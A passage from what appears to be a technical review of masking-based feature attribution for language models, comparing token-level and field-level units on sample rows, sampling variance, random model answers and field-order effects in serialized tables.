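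Unit size probably affects the last two problems in opposite ways. Removing a whole paragraph may leave so little information that the model refuses or asks for more. Removing one token rarely does this, but it slightly changes the form of the input, and the token's real effect may be no larger than the effect of a missing comma. Herrewijnen and colleagues tested neither possibility in their opinion paper. Sun takes a more moderate view and recommends using removal tests alongside other evidence, partly because they can also remove context that the remaining words depend on.

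Analysts can reduce the problem by choosing the replacement carefully. Saifullah and colleagues randomly replaced 10% to 80% of the units with each candidate, such as a mask token, a padding token or zeros, and chose the one that lowered the model's performance least. They reason that every candidate removes the same information, so any extra drop in performance probably comes from the strangeness of the input. For one model they examined in detail, the mask token lowered performance least when it replaced text, which is unsurprising because models of this kind learn language partly by filling in masked words.

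The argument works for replacements that carry no content, but not for choosing between a mask token and another plausible value. For example, replacing an age of 50 with 49 would do very little damage, but only because it leaves most of the information in place.

### Training a model on masks

A developer can also make masked inputs familiar by training the model on them. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this with Steerling-8B, presented in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Steerling-8B learns to restore tokens that the training program has replaced with a mask token, whereas most language models learn to predict the next token. The share of masked tokens varies from none to all. The mask token therefore comes to stand for missing information, and the developers describe masked inputs as "in-distribution by construction", meaning that the model saw inputs of this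 kind in training.

The loss in performance appears to be moderate. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models, which used two to 16 times as much computing power for training. But the approach doesn't help explain an existing model that learned only from complete text.

Training on masks would also make partly masked numbers less misleading. If a mask token replaces the "5" in "age:50", a model trained this way can treat the age as an unknown number ending in 0. The score for the "5" then compares 50 with that unknown age rather than with an age of 0.

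Random masking doesn't make every masked input equally familiar. Suppose that a training program masks each of *n* tokens with probability *t*, and draws *t* evenly between 0 and 1 for each text. The chance that it masks one particular set of *k* tokens and leaves the others alone is

$$\int_0^1 t^k(1-t)^{n-k}\,dt=\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}$$

For the 11-token income row, the probability is 1 in 132 for a particular token and 1 in 3,960 for a particular four-token field. Training would therefore include the row with only that token missing 30 times as often as the row with only that field missing. A model doesn't need to be trained on an exact pattern to handle it, but nothing in this kind of training favours whole fields. A developer who plans to mask fields could also mask them whole during training.

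A model trained on masked text may also become worse at handling gaps if the developer then fine-tunes it as a classifier on complete rows only. Including rows with missing fields in the fine-tuning data would be a simple precaution, although it produces a somewhat different model from the one the developer would otherwise have used.

### Is a missing field more familiar than a missing token?

There is a good argument that removing a whole field leaves a more natural input than removing a single token. A row without an age looks like a complete row from a table that has no age column, and language models are trained on tables with many different columns. A row that contains "work:private" because a token was removed looks like a typing error. The argument is weaker for a model fine-tuned on a single table, because its fine-tuning data may include thousands of rows with the same 14 fields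 and none with 13.

Familiarity isn't enough, though, because a broken number such as "age:0" looks normal but is false. Omitting the whole field avoids this error.

The available measurements don't compare larger units with smaller ones. The study by Shysheya and colleagues and the TabuLa-8B study found that language models cope fairly well with missing fields, but neither deleted parts of fields. Saifullah and colleagues compared different replacements for whole words but didn't vary the size of the unit. The FeatureSHAP paper, *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, acknowledges that removing whole units may produce unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't measure how often this happens or whether removing single tokens is worse.

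An analyst could test this on labelled rows by comparing the model's accuracy after deleting a whole field with its accuracy after deleting one token of that field. Deleting one token leaves the rest of the field in place, so a model that read the partial field correctly should be at least as accurate as it is without the field. If accuracy is clearly lower with the partial field, the model must be misreading it, and token-level scores for that field are not reliable. With 14 fields of five tokens each, the check takes 84 queries per row, not counting the one for the full row.

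## Do larger units give more stable explanations?

Larger units should make scores less noisy when the analyst samples coalitions at random or the model's answers vary randomly. They don't help when the prediction depends on how a row is written. In prose, they can also add variation because someone has to decide where each unit ends. These claims are mostly inferences from how the methods work, since no study seems to have repeated explanations at several granularities on the same inputs. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* moves LIME from tokens to sentences partly because token-level changes produce noise, but it gives this as a reason without measuring it. The rank agreement of 0.46 between Burton and Al Moubayed's maskers doesn't show which masker gives steadier scores.

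### Which coalitions the analyst samples

A TokenSHAP or TabSHAP score is the average output score with the unit minus the average without it. If the analyst draws *N* coalitions at random, each average covers about *N*/2 of them. With σ² for the variance of the output score, the variance of a unit's score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}=\frac{4\sigma^2}{N}$$

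To score a field of *k* tokens, the analyst can mask it whole or add up *k* token scores. If the errors in the token scores are nearly independent, their variances add up, and the sum has a variance of 4*k*σ²/*N*. Adding up four token scores therefore gives twice the standard error of masking the field whole. With 800 coalitions and σ = 0.1, the standard error rises from 0.007 to 0.014, and the analyst would need 3,200 coalitions to make the sum as precise as the whole-field score.

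The formula assumes independent draws in which each unit is present half the time. TabSHAP departs from this slightly because it always includes the leave-one-out coalitions and never repeats a coalition. Avoiding repeats helps a lot for short rows. A row of eight fields has only 256 coalitions, so the analyst can query them all and remove all sampling noise, whereas the same row split into 32 tokens has more than four billion coalitions.

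The comparison also assumes that the output score varies equally under both kinds of masking, which is often false. Suppose a row has 14 fields of four tokens each, and the fields have equal, additive effects. The table compares summed token scores with scores from whole-field masking, using the same number of coalitions for both. Each figure is expressed as a multiple of the whole-field value.

| How the model uses a field's four tokens | Variance of the output score | Expected field score | Standard error | Standard error relative to the score |
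|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token carries the whole effect | 1 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Each token carries a quarter | 0.25 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| It needs all four tokens | 0.23 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Any one token is enough | 0.23 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

When each token accounts for a quarter of the effect, masking whole fields has almost no advantage, because masking single tokens changes the output less. Serialized rows are probably closer to the other cases, since in "age:50" the number may account for most of the effect, while the field name and the colon mainly add noise.

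In *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of noise for single words. They explained the prompt "What is the meaning of life?" ten times, using 64 altered prompts each time. The standard deviation of the word scores was 0.005 for GPT-3.5, 0.033 for Claude 2.1 and 0.066 for Llama 3.1 70B, all older models. These figures combine variation from sampling the altered prompts with variation from randomness in the models' answers, and the experiment did not test units larger than a word.

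The sampling strategy matters for larger units too. Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, used sentences as units to explain answers to questions about several documents. They compared leave-one-out with Sparse-K, which masks several sentences at once and fits a linear model to the results. They measured how well each method ranked the sentences that human annotators had marked as evidence above the others, with 0.5 as chance. For texts of two or three sentences, Sparse-K scored 0.89 and leave-one-out scored 0.77. For texts of nine to eleven sentences, the scores fell to 0.62 and 0.50.

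Sparse-K had two advantages in this comparison. Picov and Goru reported its best settings for each text length, chosen on the same examples used for the comparison. It also used more queries than leave-one-out on longer texts. If the logarithm in their formula is natural, it used about 21 queries for 11 sentences, while leave-one-out used 11. They call their scores stable but report no repeated runs. They also tested single words, but on different questions, so the results don't show whether sentences or words are better units.

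### Random answers

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same masked prompt can produce different answers. Chaudhary and colleagues avoid this in TabSHAP by reading the class probabilities directly, so runs differ only in their choice of coalitions. If a company doesn't release probabilities, the analyst can reduce the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) report in *Robustness is Important* that even then, GPT-4o-mini can give slightly different answers to the same prompt.

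Randomness in the model's answers also weakens the guarantees of the Shapley value. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) worked out which of these guarantees still hold under four implementations. The sliding-window method masks only units inside a window of neighbours, then averages each unit's scores over the windows that contain it. The last column applies their formulas for the computation required to a row of 14 fields.

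| Implementation | Scores add up to the total effect | Interchangeable units get equal scores | A unit with no effect gets zero | Queries for 14 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coalitions, with a new answer each time | No | Yes | Yes | 229,376 |
| All coalitions, with saved answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | 16,384 |
| Sliding window of three units | No | No | Yes | At most 96 |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | 15 |

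The scores normally add up because each intermediate coalition's output score appears in the total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the analyst queries the model separately for each appearance, the two values can differ and no longer cancel. Saving the first score and reusing it prevents this and requires fewer queries.

Two of the guarantees are weaker than the table suggests. A unit gets zero only if adding it never changes the observed output score. With random answers, even an irrelevant field will usually seem to change the score, so it will rarely get exactly zero. For the same reason, interchangeable units will rarely get exactly equal scores. Saving answers doesn't fix this, because the saved answers are themselves random. A second run with new answers gives different scores, which again add up exactly. Naudot and colleagues warn that saved answers can make the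 model seem less random than it is.

They suggest averaging several answers for each coalition, which reduces the noise but doesn't make the scores add up. It also may not be the best use of queries. If the answers to one prompt have variance τ² and the analyst collects *r* answers for each of *N* random coalitions, a unit's score has a variance of about

$$\frac{4}{N}\left(\sigma^2+\frac{\tau^2}{r}\right)=\frac{4\,(r\sigma^2+\tau^2)}{Q},\qquad Q=rN$$

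For a fixed number of queries *Q*, this is smallest when *r* is 1. Querying a new coalition is therefore more useful than querying an old one again, as long as new ones remain. With eight whole fields, the analyst soon runs out of new coalitions and can spend the remaining queries on repeats.

Naudot and colleagues also tested the implementations by asking GPT-4.1-mini which disease a patient had, treating each of four to ten symptoms as a unit. As a reference, they used scores computed from all coalitions with new answers. The scores from saved answers agreed with the reference most consistently, followed by those from the sliding window, while those from leave-one-out fluctuated most. Running time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for the two methods that use all coalitions, and roughly in proportion to it for the other two. The reference scores also varied randomly, which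 accounts for some of the disagreement.

Larger units should make explanations less sensitive to randomness in the model's answers, because removing a whole field usually changes the output more than removing one token, while the random variation stays about the same. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) describes a way to separate the effect of a change from this variation. It collects several answers to the unchanged prompt to measure how much they vary by chance, then tests whether the answers to a changed prompt differ by more. Testing fewer units also produces fewer false positives. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, 70 irrelevant tokens produce 3.5 on average and 14 irrelevant fields produce 0.7.

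### Where the boundaries fall

Table fields have fixed boundaries, so boundary placement is mainly a problem in prose. If the analyst splits the earlier review sentence "The starter was superb but the main course was cold" after "superb", the two units score 0.30 and −0.29. If the split comes one word earlier, they score 0 and 0.01.

Shifting a boundary by one word isn't always this harmful. If every word in a 20-word passage has the same effect, losing one word reduces the passage's score by a twentieth, while a two-word phrase would lose half. Large units are most sensitive to their boundaries when their words have opposite effects.

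Automatic splitters can also place boundaries differently from run to run, as FeatureSHAP's did for many descriptions. The analyst can save one split and reuse it, but then won't see whether another reasonable split would give different scores. Explaining the same text with several splits would show this.

Explanations that use small units can also be unstable because credit can move between neighbouring tokens that carry similar information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) tested this on DistilBERT. After small random changes to the model's weights, the token rankings for ten sentences had an average correlation of 0.64 across versions. When the versions came from fine-tuning instead, 14.5% of adjacent token pairs changed order. The paper gives "very" and "good" as an example of related neighbours, and masking them as one unit would hide any exchange of credit between them. But the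 evidence is preliminary, and the scores came from the model's attention, not from masking.

### The order and format of a row

Reordering a table's columns can change a language model's prediction, even though the information in each row stays the same. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on artificial data in which the answer was a weighted sum of ten variables plus a little noise. With examples in the prompt, reordering the variables changed the average error by 0.1% to 12%. After fine-tuning, reordering changed it by at most 3%, but switching from sentences to JSON, a format of names and values, changed it by up to 24%. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reordering changed the error by 0.01%.

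Newer models still have this problem to varying degrees. *Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?* (2025) found that GPT-5 performed about equally well with three table formats, while DeepSeek did noticeably better with JSON. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) varied the order of the answer labels and the order and position of the examples in the prompt. Across ten frontier models, these changes altered 8.5% to 61.5% of predictions, even though the models always chose the most likely next token.

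If a new order changes how the model makes its prediction, a faithful explanation should change too, whatever the unit. But a new format can change how the text divides into tokens. This can alter the sum of a field's token scores even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed, whereas the score from masking the whole field would stay the same.

Some scoring methods depend on field order even when they mask whole fields. In the income row with two education columns, either column is enough for the model. With a sliding window of two fields and the order age, work class, education, education-num, the education columns score 0.045 and 0.09. If education moves to the front, no window contains both columns and each scores zero, although the model treats both orders identically.

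Order may matter most for fields that the model must combine. *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (2026) found that a model recovers relations between values more reliably when the format keeps them close together. Reordering the columns could therefore strengthen or weaken an interaction between fields. Omitting a field also brings its neighbours closer together, so the field's score may include a small effect of the new layout.

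Existing tests of explanations cover changes of wording better than changes of field order:

- Dehghani and colleagues added a trivial token to the end of ten prompts and compared the sets of most important words before and after. The average overlap, meaning the shared words as a fraction of all the words in either set, was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1.
- *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) measured how often explanations flipped. Replacing words with synonyms, or translating the text into another language and back, caused flips in only 2% to 3% of cases. Shuffling the words caused flips in 69% of cases for models like BERT and 22% for models like Llama. Larger models were more stable, with an average of 15% for those with seven or eight billion parameters and 8% for one with 70 billion.
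- Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, compared token scores between different reviews with the same label. The average similarity fell from 0.110 to 0.095 when they paraphrased the reviews. It was low to begin with, which is unsurprising for different reviews, and it doesn't show how much one review's explanation changed.

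None of these tests compares units of different sizes. For future work, AlMarri and colleagues recommend varying the field order and separators in serialized rows to see whether the explanations change. Chaudhary and colleagues use a single format throughout. A direct test would explain the same rows in several field orders, both by field and by token, with the same number of queries for each.

An analyst who masks whole fields can also shuffle their order before every query, which is impossible with individual tokens. The scores then average over many orders without any extra queries, although they become somewhat noisier. Shuffling suits questions about the model in general, but not a model that always receives its fields in one fixed order, because the scores would describe how it handles orders it never receives in use.

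### Scores that are stable and wrong

Stability is easy to achieve without learning anything about the model. Treating the whole row as one unit gives the same score every time, as long as the model is deterministic. Leave-one-out on the row with two education columns is just as repeatable, and it always gives both columns a score of zero.

Replacing the model with a steadier one has a similar risk. In Picov and Goru's method, the large model answers once, and a smaller model then computes the probability of that answer given each masked input. This removes the randomness of repeated answers, but the scores describe the smaller model, so they could be perfectly repeatable and still fail to reflect what the large model relied on.

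*XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) uses a gradient-based method to explain a model's uncertainty, defined as the gap between the highest and lowest probability the model allows for an answer. On four artificial medical questions, token rankings from different sample sizes had a median correlation of 0.995. Yet the sum of the token contributions typically differed from the required total by 0.065, well above the tolerance of 0.01.

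Another test by Achara and colleagues shows that an accurate calculation can still explain the wrong comparison. Adding a test result to one question lowered the uncertainty by 0.479. They had to align the two versions of the question before comparing them token by token, and the alignment changed the difference to an increase of 0.003. The token contributions added up almost exactly to 0.003, so they explained the altered comparison, not the original. Masking can cause the same kind of error. When it leaves a broken number such as "age:0" in a query, repeating the query only confirms the misleading score.
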